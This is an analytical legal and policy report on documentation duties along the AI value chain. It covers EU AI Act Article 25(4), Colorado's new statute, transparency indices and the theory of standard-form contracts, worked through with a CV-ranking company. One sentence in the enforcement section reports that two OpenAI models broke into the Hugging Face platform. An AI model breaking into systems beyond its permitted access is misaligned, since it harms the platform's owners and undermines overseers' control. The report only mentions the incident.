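For the ranking company, the most important provision will be Article 25(4). It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model used in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system's provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The original text mentioned systems, tools, services, components and processes. The 2026 amendment added AI models, which removes any doubt that foundation models are covered.

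Unlike Article 53, this provision has no exemption for open-source foundation models. The developer of an open model might therefore have no general duty to downstream firms but still need an agreement with each one that builds a high-risk system. It is hard to see how this would work when thousands of firms can download the model without telling the developer.

The ranking company may also lose the benefit of Article 25(4) if its tool is exempt as a product already on the market, because the company would then have no high-risk duties that the agreement could help it meet.

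### Whether click-through terms are enough

Terms that a customer accepts online can probably count as a written agreement. Article 25(4) does not require a signature or individual negotiation. In the El Majdoub case of 2015, the Court of Justice held that terms accepted by a click met a requirement for a written agreement, because the customer could print and save them. The case concerned clauses that choose a court, so it is only a guide to how Article 25(4) applies.

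The content of today's terms is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI promise customers so little information about their models that neither company's terms would be likely to satisfy Article 25(4) if it applied today.

Model providers could fix this without negotiating with each customer by offering a standard addendum to those with high-risk systems. They already offer standard data processing addenda to comply with the GDPR, which also requires a contract with specified contents when one firm processes personal data for another. The new addendum would have to specify what the model provider will supply, not just copy the wording of Article 25(4) of the AI Act, because the article requires the parties to specify this.

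If a provider refused to make an agreement, the ranking company could also be in breach, because Article 25(4) places the duty on both sides. The 2026 amendment added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the infringements punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. If the ranking company had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €120,000. It could face that fine for lacking an agreement it had repeatedly asked for, although a sensible regulator would pursue the model provider first.

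### How far the supplier's duty goes

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an issue paper for CERRE, gives the most detailed account of how Article 25(4) could work. As a minimum, he argues, a supplier should provide all the information relevant to compliance that the system's provider cannot reasonably obtain for itself. For a hiring tool, his suggested categories would include:

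- risks that the supplier has identified, and the scope of its tests;
- how much performance varies between contexts and over time, and what might make it worse;
- the results of any bias assessments of the training data;
- updates, and serious incidents involving other systems that use the same model;
- relevant logs, if the company suspects that its tool has become risky.

These categories cover most of what only the model provider knows. Schnurr offers them as proposals for discussion, and would also limit customers to requests that relate to a specific duty under the Act. Customers should be able to ask for more when the component has more influence on the system's risks. The ranking company would have a strong claim to information under these rules, because the model produces every score.

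Schnurr also separates information that a supplier should send without being asked, such as news of an update, from information that it should supply on request. Sending news of updates unasked would help with the age bias, since the company can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Very sensitive information could go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, though Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for this.

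His most contentious proposal would let suppliers avoid their duties under Article 25(4) by prohibiting high-risk uses in their terms. He argues that a supplier should owe these duties only if it has a direct contract with the system's provider that concerns the high-risk system. Otherwise, rules meant for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services, such as a search engine that an AI agent uses. A ban in the terms would not protect a supplier that knew about the high-risk use and accepted it, for instance by marketing its model for hiring.

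The text gives little support for this opt-out. Schnurr, writing in June 2026, points out that Article 25(2) contains one and Article 25(4) does not. The final amendment later rewrote both paragraphs and still put the exception only in Article 25(2), so it is hard to treat the omission as an oversight. CERRE discloses that its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, although the paper represents only Schnurr's views. Microsoft sells access to models, so it would benefit from an opt-out.

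Even without an opt-out, a supplier could argue that a standard API contract does not concern any particular high-risk system. The ranking company could weaken this argument by asking its model provider for an Article 25(4) agreement and explaining in writing what the tool does, so that the provider could no longer claim not to know.

### What an employer can ask for

An employer that only uses the ranking tool has no right to the information in Annex XII, because Article 53(1)(b) gives that right only to firms that integrate a model into an AI system. The employer has to rely on the ranking company's instructions for use and whatever the model provider publishes, including the summary of training data.

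An employer that builds its own tool to rank applicants, for use by its own recruiters, would count as a provider and could ask the model provider for information directly. An employer that buys the same tool from another company could not, even though it uses the same model for the same purpose and its applicants face the same risks. It could partly solve this by requiring in its contract that the seller pass its questions on to the model provider.

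### Enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office could not enforce Article 53 during the first year the article applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

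It used one of those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives an account from the recipients' side, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He reports that the requests bore the title "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. They showed that the AI Office expected providers to have:

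- checked whether their models count as general-purpose models, and whether they pose systemic risk;
- drafted the required documentation;
- appointed a representative;
- signed the Code of Practice or complied with its three chapters in another way.

Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Providers have good reason to answer, because the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

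The Commission's requests for documentation could help downstream firms indirectly. Article 91, as reproduced by Better Regulation, lets the Commission ask for everything a provider has written under Article 53. This includes the information meant for downstream firms, so the AI Office can check whether it is good enough without waiting for a complaint. But downstream firms don't receive the provider's answers, which go only to the AI Office.

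The AI Office does not always learn about problems early. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

National authorities will handle much of the enforcement of Article 25, and many are behind schedule. The same article reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

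### Complaining about a model provider

If the provider ignores the ranking company's request, the company can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) provides a form that firms fill in, sign and send by email, in any official EU language. The company has to explain why it is a downstream provider, and which rules it believes the model provider has broken and why. Attaching the original request and any reply would help by showing what the company asked for and how long it waited.

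The channel covers only Articles 53 to 55, so a complaint about a missing Article 25(4) agreement would have to go elsewhere. The employer is not a downstream provider, so it cannot use the channel.

Complaints are not anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused provider can access the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case. A company with 40 employees may hesitate to accuse the supplier that its only product depends on. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a complaint as a ground for suspension, but the company might still worry about its next renewal or request for help.

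A successful complaint might get the company the documentation it asked for, but no compensation. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so if the company needs to know within a month whether an update is safe, it should test the update itself while it waits.

### The missing guidelines

The Commission could resolve many of these uncertainties by explaining how it reads Article 25. The Act requires it to issue guidelines on the article but sets no date. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's plans, which include one set of guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modifications. Schnurr reports that downstream firms are already asking their suppliers for clarity. These firms also need time to negotiate, so guidelines issued in late 2027 would be too late to help much with the first agreements.

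Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that responsibility for a risk should depend on who controls its source, who can foresee it, who benefits from the system and who can reduce the risk. These principles could guide the Commission. For an age bias in the model, control and the ability to reduce the risk would place responsibility mainly on the model provider, which controls the training and has the expertise to change it. The ranking company can foresee the harm to applicants more easily, and both companies profit. The principles therefore support sharing the work, with the provider reporting what it finds and the ranking company testing the model on CVs.

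Teichmann is more optimistic about the current law than its text justifies. He writes that Article 53 requires model providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but that phrase comes from Annex IV, not Article 53 or Annex XII. Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document, so the duty falls on the ranking company. Teichmann's proposals would help close this gap. He wants a standard format for model documentation, an online portal where providers post it, and recommended contract clauses that require providers to report newly discovered risks.

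### Colorado's duties to deployers

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 53, but Colorado has gone further than most states. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, so it applies to tools that rank CVs.

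Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the developer of such a tool must give each deployer:

- its intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it;
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its results;
- the information that the deployer needs for its notices to the people affected.

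The developer must also tell deployers, within a reasonable time, about updates likely to materially affect the tool's results and about changes to the tool's known limitations. It can use public release notes if it tells each deployer about them directly. It may protect trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information that the deployer needs for its own notices. Article 53 has no such rule, so a European firm may not know that its provider has left something out.

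The ranking company is a developer under this law, and an employer in Denver that uses its tool is a deployer. The employer therefore has a right to information from the ranking company that it would not have under Article 53. The ranking company has no similar right to information from its model provider, because the law requires developers to inform deployers but not other developers. The ranking company must still warn the employer about updates that it should know will change the results, even if the model provider has not warned it.

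The model provider may not count as a developer. The definition includes companies that make a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in such a tool, but excludes those that do not actually know that someone has integrated their component into one. It also excludes chatbots and similar tools that nobody markets or configures for important decisions, if a usage policy forbids such use. As under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, a ban in the usage policy can reduce what a provider must disclose.

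The repealed law would have required developers to tell deployers and the state's attorney general about known discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Under the new law, a developer that found an age bias would still have to tell deployers within a "reasonable time", but it would not have a fixed deadline or a specific duty to tell the attorney general.

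Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure rules, so the employer cannot use them to sue the ranking company over missing documents. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the law also bars developers and deployers from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, which could limit the indemnities described in the previous section.

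### California and New York

California's privacy regulations also cover automated decisions, but DLA Piper (2026) finds that they do not impose documentation duties on developers comparable to Colorado's.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. When they release a new model, they must publish a report covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, not to their customers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents to the state.

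Neither law gives customers the right to ask for more than the developer publishes. Customers can use the published reports to check, for example, whether the developer restricts their intended use. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply fully by explaining how it tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, without mentioning how the model scores older job applicants.

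## What documentation downstream firms receive in practice

The ranking company can read a great deal about its model before it asks the provider for anything, because the large model providers publish long reports, guides and policies that anyone can download. A firm that uses the model through a cloud platform or a software vendor can read the same documents, but may find it harder to tell which ones describe the model it is running.

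### System cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the version for general use, and its extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The ranking company should include security engineers' CVs in its tests, because the tool might return no score if a CV set off these safeguards.

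A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes the card as more than 200 pages long. At two minutes a page, an employee would need almost seven hours to read it, and would have to read another card for the next model.

Much of a system card concerns severe misuse. Another recent Anthropic card lists tests covering hacking ability, harmful requests, child safety, election integrity and malicious use of agents. Downstream firms benefit from these tests because few could run them themselves. A company with 40 employees probably has no experts in finding software vulnerabilities, and the usage policy might forbid it from running the hacking tests. The same card has sections on self-harm and eating disorders, which would help the maker of a symptom checker decide what to test first.

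For hiring, the most relevant item in that card is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes in which a stereotype might suggest an answer. For example, a scene might mention an older and a younger colleague learning new software, followed by a question about who found it difficult. If the scene doesn't reveal this, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the older colleague is biased. But the benchmark doesn't test how a model scores people, so a model that passes could still give older applicants' CVs four points less.

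Overall figures can also hide differences that a firm needs to know about. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or how often it makes things up, fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. If 90% of the test questions were in English and 10% in other languages, error rates of 3% in English and 15% in the other languages would give 4.2% overall. A company that receives CVs in several languages should look for a breakdown by language before relying on the overall figure.

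### How four providers compare

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This latest edition of the index covers models that were current in mid-2025.

Its 36 "downstream" questions had the best results, with an average score of 17.8 and a range from 7 to 33. However, many of them have little to do with what downstream firms need. They include questions about how many people use the model, which governments have the largest contracts for it, and whether the developer protects whistleblowers. The scores on particular topics are more informative:

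| Topic (number of questions) | Anthropic | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Capabilities and how the developer tested them (4) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks and how the developer tested them (5) | 60% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Measures to reduce risks in the model (5) | 80% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
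| Monitoring after release (7) | 57% | 43% | 43% | 71% | 100% |
| Usage policy and its enforcement (5) | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Safeguards and guidance for downstream use (5) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the most useful to the ranking company. It covers advice on responsible use and defences against attacks, which could help with instructions hidden in CVs. None of the four large providers disclosed the size of its training data or the mix of languages and subjects in it, so the first row is the least useful.

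Google described releasing its models in stages, first to internal testers, then also to trusted outsiders and a small share of users. But according to Wan and colleagues, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results when they released the models. Every developer in the index published a change log, but Mistral did not disclose how it versions and retires its models.

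Google and OpenAI filled in their own reports for the index. Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers used an AI agent to help search for those companies' documents. On 12 of the downstream questions, the agent found information about Mistral that the experts had missed. If experts missed that much, a small company easily could too, and its provider could fairly reply that the information was public.

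The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave an average score of 37, and its best scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40.69 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 questions in 2025 were new and others became stricter, though Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of transparency. Some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

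The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A firm that needs good documentation for a regulator could choose one of their models for that reason, but it would also have to weigh performance, since a well-documented model is not a safer choice if it misranks more CVs.

### The ranking company's questions

Suppose the ranking company had built its tool on Claude 4, the Anthropic model in the index. The table lists the company's main questions alongside what Anthropic had published. Most of the answers come from the index, but the one on older applicants comes from the newer system card with the bias benchmark, and those on hiring, retirement and languages come from Anthropic's usage policy and developer documentation.

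| Question | What Anthropic has published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May we use the model to rank applicants? | Yes, with human review and disclosure | Answered |
| How will we learn of changes and retirement? | A change log, and a promise of 60 days' notice of retirement | Answered |
| How can we defend the tool against attacks? | Recommended safeguards for developers | Answered |
| Did anyone outside Anthropic test the model? | The organisations it hired to evaluate risks | Answered |
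| What dangers did the testers find? | Results for the risks that Anthropic chose to test | Partly answered |
| Does the model treat older applicants worse? | A general test for stereotypes | Partly answered |
| How well does it handle CVs in Maltese? | Scores relative to English for more than a dozen languages, but not Maltese | Partly answered |
| Whom do the training data underrepresent? | No size, languages or subject areas | Unanswered |
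| Could the model have seen the test questions during training? | No figures on overlap | Unanswered |
| Can we repeat the tests ourselves? | No complete code and prompts | Unanswered |

The company would therefore know what it may do and how to protect its tool, but would have only indirect evidence of how the model treats applicants. Anthropic has released several models since Claude 4, so the company should check the current documents before assuming that this gap remains.

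The company would also like to know whether other customers have found the same fault. The table omits this question because the index does not cover it. Wan and colleagues ask whether developers disclose security incidents and misuse incidents, but a developer could get full marks on both questions without mentioning that three other recruitment firms had complained of biased scores.

Even a clear answer in a system card may do little to protect the company if the answer is wrong, because Anthropic does not warrant its model's performance. The company can still use the card as evidence that it took reasonable care, especially if it records which version it read and what it did as a result.

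### Questions that a bank's developers had to answer

Punzi and colleagues looked at the problem from the customer's side. Academics from three institutions in Pisa worked with AI developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to write a checklist for an imaginary recruitment system. The system uses another company's model without further training. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the final decision.

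The group divided the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 items and wrote between one and 22 questions for each. Developers answer with evidence such as test results, which the compliance team uses to judge whether the system meets all 94 items. Some questions require developers to explain which languages the system supports, how it translates CVs and how they checked the translations.

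The group worked through seven sample questions about how the system scores applicants. A firm could produce much of the evidence by itself:

- To show which details it assumes will predict job performance, it could keep its instructions to the model and test how scores change when it removes a detail from a CV.
- To spot new risks, it could log inputs and outputs and set an alert for when the gap between groups becomes too large.
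- To prepare for changes by the model provider, it could track versions, monitor for unusual results and have a backup ready.

The suggested evidence includes the provider's model card for only two of the seven questions. One is how the system computes its score, and whether the firm can see the steps that another company's components perform. The other is whether the instructions for employers explain the characteristics and limits of the data. For all seven, however, the group lists extra evidence that a firm could obtain from an open model, such as an analysis of which features affect the score most.

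In section 4.2 of their paper, Punzi and colleagues argue that firms using closed models may be unable to get the evidence they need, because Annex XII entitles them to less information than regulators receive and the Code of Practice largely keeps that difference. An employer that buys a recruitment system from such a firm may in turn be unable to give a rejected applicant a meaningful explanation.

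The argument is convincing about what firms are entitled to, but it is weaker evidence of what they receive. The group derived the gaps by reading the AI Act and the Code, and did not send its questions to a model provider. It does not report how many of the 488 questions a firm could not answer without the provider's help. It plans to evaluate the checklist with real users later, so nobody yet knows how much work a small company would need to do to complete it.

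### Can the company's own tests fill the gaps?

Model providers can fairly answer some of these complaints by saying that they sell a general-purpose model and cannot foresee every use. A customer will also learn more from testing the model on its own task than from any general report. IBM and Writer, the two most transparent developers in the index, both disclose that they lack information from customers about how much those customers use the models and for what.

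A model can do well on a public test partly because it saw the questions during training, and no developer in the index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests. If the company tests the model on 500 CVs that have never been online, overlap is much less likely to distort the results. Those results are better evidence of how accurately the model ranks applicants than a 200-page system card.

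But the reply does not justify withholding what the provider already knows. A provider can publish its existing results separately for each language, or report that its testers found worse treatment of older people, without foreseeing a CV-ranking tool.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical way to document datasets, models and applications without knowing all their uses, with a separate template for each. A dataset's owner describes suitable and unsuitable uses, with hypothetical examples if necessary. Firms that later use the dataset can add their own experience under "Known Usages". An application's document refers to those for its model and data, so nobody has to write the same information twice.

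They tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that outlines people in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. A foundation model has far more uses and training data, so its documentation would be much harder to maintain. A shared list of known uses might still help. If another recruitment firm had already reported poor results with Maltese CVs, the ranking company could test those first. Customers might not want competitors to see what they are building, so the provider would probably have to remove customers' names from the list.

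### Summaries of training data

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The official template covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search it calls exhaustive found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. The count was made before the AI Office could fine providers, and may be out of date.

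Even a complete summary would not answer all of the ranking company's questions. It is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright, so it should be comprehensive without being technically detailed. It might show that a provider collected text from recruitment websites, for example, but not how many of the CVs came from people over 50.

### A reseller's register of documents

Many firms get access to models through another business. DataRobot, for example, sells a platform on which customers can build AI systems using models from several developers. Its *AI Policy* (2026, version of 9 October) includes a register of the terms and documentation for those models, with headings under each developer for technical documentation, copyright policy, training data and safety. A small company could save many hours by starting with this register.

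It would have to check the links carefully, though. The entries for Claude show why:

| Subject | Claude directly from Anthropic | Claude through Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Anthropic's transparency pages and model overview | Amazon's model cards and responsible AI resources |
| Training data | Anthropic's model report | A report on Amazon's own Nova models |
| Safety | Anthropic's safety policies and model report | An evaluation of Amazon's Nova Premier |

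Bedrock is Amazon's service for using models from several developers. In the register's entry for Claude on Bedrock, the training-data and safety links lead to material about Nova, a different family of models. Another link in the entry leads to the right material, on Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Some of the other links open a Google search instead of a document. A firm that copied the register into its technical documentation without reading the sources might therefore give a regulator evidence about the wrong model.

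Another weakness of the entry for using Claude directly is that it gives one set of links for 22 models, from Claude 2.1 to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Test results for one model may not apply to another, so the company would have to find the section on the version it uses.

DataRobot lists "n/a" under "Provider's Training Data Summary" for the Cohere and Mistral models it offers on Bedrock. This could mean that the developer does not yet need a summary, that it has not published one, or that DataRobot could not find it. The customer would have to act differently in each case. If the model is old enough that its summary is not due until August 2027, the customer could wait. If the summary is overdue, the customer could ask the developer for it and complain to the AI Office. If DataRobot missed it, the customer might find it on the developer's website.

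For technical documentation, the register links to a separate Mistral governance page for each of the four models, which is more precise than sharing one set of links between 22 models. But DataRobot offers "Mistral Large" and "Mistral Small" without a version, while the links are for Large 3 and Small 3. A customer should confirm that it is using those versions before relying on the pages.

### Obligations that come with a reseller

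The customer also takes on more terms, because DataRobot requires its users to follow each developer's terms "as though they were utilizing the product or service directly". For Claude on Bedrock, the register lists four AWS documents and six Anthropic documents, including both companies' usage rules. The customer has to follow these documents as well as its agreement with DataRobot and DataRobot's AI policy.

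One rule in that policy could stop the ranking company altogether. DataRobot bans evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour or personal traits, as part of its summary of the practices that the AI Act prohibits. The Act's ban is narrower, covering only scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. DataRobot probably means to forbid only what the Act forbids, since it refers to Article 5, but a literal reader could conclude that its customers may not rank applicants. As with OpenAI's similar ban, the company should get a written answer from DataRobot first.

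Customers are more reliably bound by developers' rules than covered by their promises. The policy makes users subject to Anthropic's terms but does not clearly extend Anthropic's copyright indemnity to them. If a publisher sued over text in the tool's explanations, the ranking company would have to read Amazon's terms and its own agreements with DataRobot to find out whether anyone had agreed to defend it.

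A cloud platform may also run the model differently from its developer. For example, it might use quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing power, and can change some outputs. The index assesses whether developers disclose the quantization of the models they serve through their main distribution channels. A firm that buys through a cloud platform should test the model there, even if it has already tested it through the developer's API.

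### Open-weight models

The documentation of open-weight models varies greatly. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million documentation pages on Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small applications. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, contained a relevant English-language reference to the AI Act.

The other pages may still be useful, and their owners are not necessarily breaking the law. Many of the items are not foundation models, and an owner can describe a model's weaknesses without mentioning the Act. Of 1,012 model pages that do mention the Act, 955 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that these statements focused on who was responsible rather than on how anyone had complied.

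Some owners placed the responsibility on users, and others placed it on the developers of the models they had built on. A firm might download a modified open model that neither its new owner nor the original developer has tested. The new owner might refer the firm to the original developer, who disclaims responsibility for modifications.

The Act gives a downstream firm little help if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Model owners may also misjudge whether the rules apply to them. One owner claimed that its model was outside the rules because its training used less computing power than a certain threshold. That threshold came from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not from the Act's definition.

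Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also describe a study by Mamirov and colleagues, who compared 100 model cards with the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information about safety and interpretability.

### Who owes information without a direct contract

Under the AI Act, who has to inform the ranking company depends partly on how it gets the model:

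| How the company gets the model | Who owes it information about the model now | Who may have to agree further help in writing from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Through a cloud platform | The developer | The cloud company, and possibly the developer |
| Through a software vendor | The developer | The vendor, and possibly the cloud company and developer |
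| As open weights | The developer, unless exempt | The developer, though it may not know who its users are |

The second column reflects Article 53, and the last reflects Article 25(4), which leaves it unclear how many agreements a long chain needs. DataRobot describes itself in its policy as a component supplier under that article, so a customer will at least know whom to ask first.

Suppose the ranking company uses Claude through DataRobot and Bedrock, and scores for older applicants suddenly fall. DataRobot can check whether it changed its own software, and Amazon can check how it runs the model, but only Anthropic would know what its testers found before release. The company can ask Anthropic for that information directly under Article 53.

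The ranking company would normally bring any claim for money against DataRobot first, because its contract is with DataRobot. But DataRobot might have no information about the fault and no promise from Anthropic that it could enforce. The ranking company would then have a legal right to ask Anthropic about the model, but its contract would be with DataRobot, which could not answer.

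## Why standard terms come out one-sided, and whether that is a fault

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers, yet both cap their general liability at a year's fees and neither promises customers its test results. If customers wanted better terms, one of the two companies could offer them and take business from the other. Legal scholars have argued since the 1940s about why sellers often don't do this and whether buyers are worse off. Most wrote mainly about consumers, but their theories lead to different conclusions about the ranking company's contract.

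### Power, or habit

The law professor Friedrich Kessler gave the best-known explanation in *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943). He argued that a buyer who needs something cannot shop around for better terms if the seller has a monopoly or if all its competitors use the same clauses. By enforcing those clauses, courts let a private company make rules for people who had no say in them. Open Casebook's *Contract as a Principle of Order*, an introduction to contract law, repeats the thesis that freedom of contract lets a business "legislate by contract in a substantially authoritarian manner".

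Usage policies fit this description well. Anthropic's human-review rule for hiring, for instance, applies to employers that have never dealt with Anthropic. A parliament could have made the same rule, but only after a debate and a vote. But the rule also protects applicants, so private lawmaking is not always bad for outsiders.

Kessler's explanation of where the terms come from is less well supported. Helveston and Jacobs (2014), in *The Incoherent Role of Bargaining Power in Contract Law*, point out that courts and scholars rely heavily on "bargaining power" but have largely left it undefined. In *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, Marotta-Wurgler studied 647 software licences and found little evidence that companies with large market shares or in concentrated markets used more one-sided terms than others.

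Edwards and colleagues found a similar pattern in generative AI. Their pilot study of early 2023 examined 13 services that produced text, images, audio or video. The providers were based in several countries and ranged from small start-ups to large companies such as Google and Baidu. Almost all the services gave users ownership of the outputs, and every one made users responsible if an output infringed copyright. The clauses were much alike whatever the provider's size or nationality. They suggest that large companies reused terms they already had, while small ones copied the style of social media companies. Market power does not explain why a start-up with few customers used the same clauses as Google, but copying would. Customers looking for better terms face the same result under either explanation.

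Edwards and colleagues mainly argue that model providers write terms as if they ran online platforms. A video-sharing site stores what its users upload, and the law shields it from much of the liability for that material if it acts on complaints. The providers in the study similarly took requests to remove infringing material, threatened to ban offenders and left the risk with users. But a user of a model supplies only the prompt, and the model generates the content. The researchers therefore conclude that providers want the protection platforms get without having the same justification for it. They propose that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to have clear terms and enforce them fairly, be extended to foundation models.

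The argument applies well to the ranking tool, since nobody uploaded the score that the model gave an older applicant. But it is incomplete, because the company's instructions influence the score far more than a video site's users influence the site's software. It is also out of date on copyright, because Anthropic and OpenAI now promise to pay their business customers' copyright damages, which platforms do not normally do for their users. For accuracy and bias, the providers still leave most of the risk with the customer.

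The study covers contracts between businesses in less depth. The abstract of an earlier version mentions downstream firms, but the team left them for later research, partly because it could not obtain the terms of Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The team suspected that small businesses faced similar imbalances, but had no contracts between businesses to check this against.

### What a customer agrees to with a click

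Even if nobody abused their power, it is unclear what the ranking company agreed to when it accepted forty pages of terms online. Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the US Uniform Commercial Code, offered an influential answer in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that someone who signs a form specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed, such as the price, and gives "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as those terms are not unreasonable and do not undercut what the parties discussed.

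Under this theory, the ranking company has agreed to most of its contract, including the clauses on invoices and confidentiality and probably some liability cap. Llewellyn's limits would exclude a few terms. Suppose the company chose OpenAI for its copyright indemnity. The exclusion for outputs used "in combination with" other products would, if read literally, remove nearly all of that protection. A court following Llewellyn could reject that reading.

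*Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) argues that blanket assent works as well for online contracts as for paper ones, provided that courts keep their existing powers to reject unfair terms. *Castles in the Air* (Meiklejohn, 1994) calls blanket assent an appealing account of deals between two bureaucracies that both use standard forms, but says it lacks empirical support. That criticism matters for a company whose developer clicked "I agree" without telling anyone.

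Todd Rakoff, a Harvard law professor, would reverse the presumption. In *The Law and Sociology of Boilerplate* (2006), he restates his 1983 position that courts should presume that "invisible" terms, which customers neither bargain over nor compare when they shop, are unenforceable. The drafter would have to show that a term deserved enforcement. If the drafter failed, the court would apply the ordinary rules of contract law instead. Rakoff acknowledges that this has never been the law.

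His rule would change who pays for the ranking company's $2 million loss. The price and the model's abilities are visible terms, and so is the promise not to train on customer data, because many firms ask about it. The cap is probably invisible to a company with 40 employees. If a court struck it out, the company could claim the whole loss from a provider that broke the contract, as long as the loss was foreseeable. But the company still wouldn't get the provider's test results, because ordinary contract law does not generally oblige a seller to disclose what it knows. Llewellyn's theory has the same weakness. Both deal with how courts should treat bad terms, but the company's main problem is that the contract has no term requiring the provider to share those results.

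Margaret Jane Radin's book *Boilerplate* (2013) makes a more fundamental objection, that companies use mass-market forms to delete rights that legislatures and courts have given people, such as the right to sue. *Of Priors and Disconnects* (Radin 2014) summarises her reasoning. When a court enforces a contract, the state coerces someone, and the usual justification is that the person voluntarily agreed to an exchange. Radin argues that some boilerplate stretches that justification "beyond the breaking point". She accepts imperfect consent, but she would not enforce clauses that people never knew existed or that leave them no realistic means of redress.

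Michelle Boardman replies that the right to sue is worth very little to the average buyer, who will probably never use it, so giving it up for a small benefit can be sensible. Radin answers that remedies also benefit society, because they let people deal with strangers without constantly guarding against harm.

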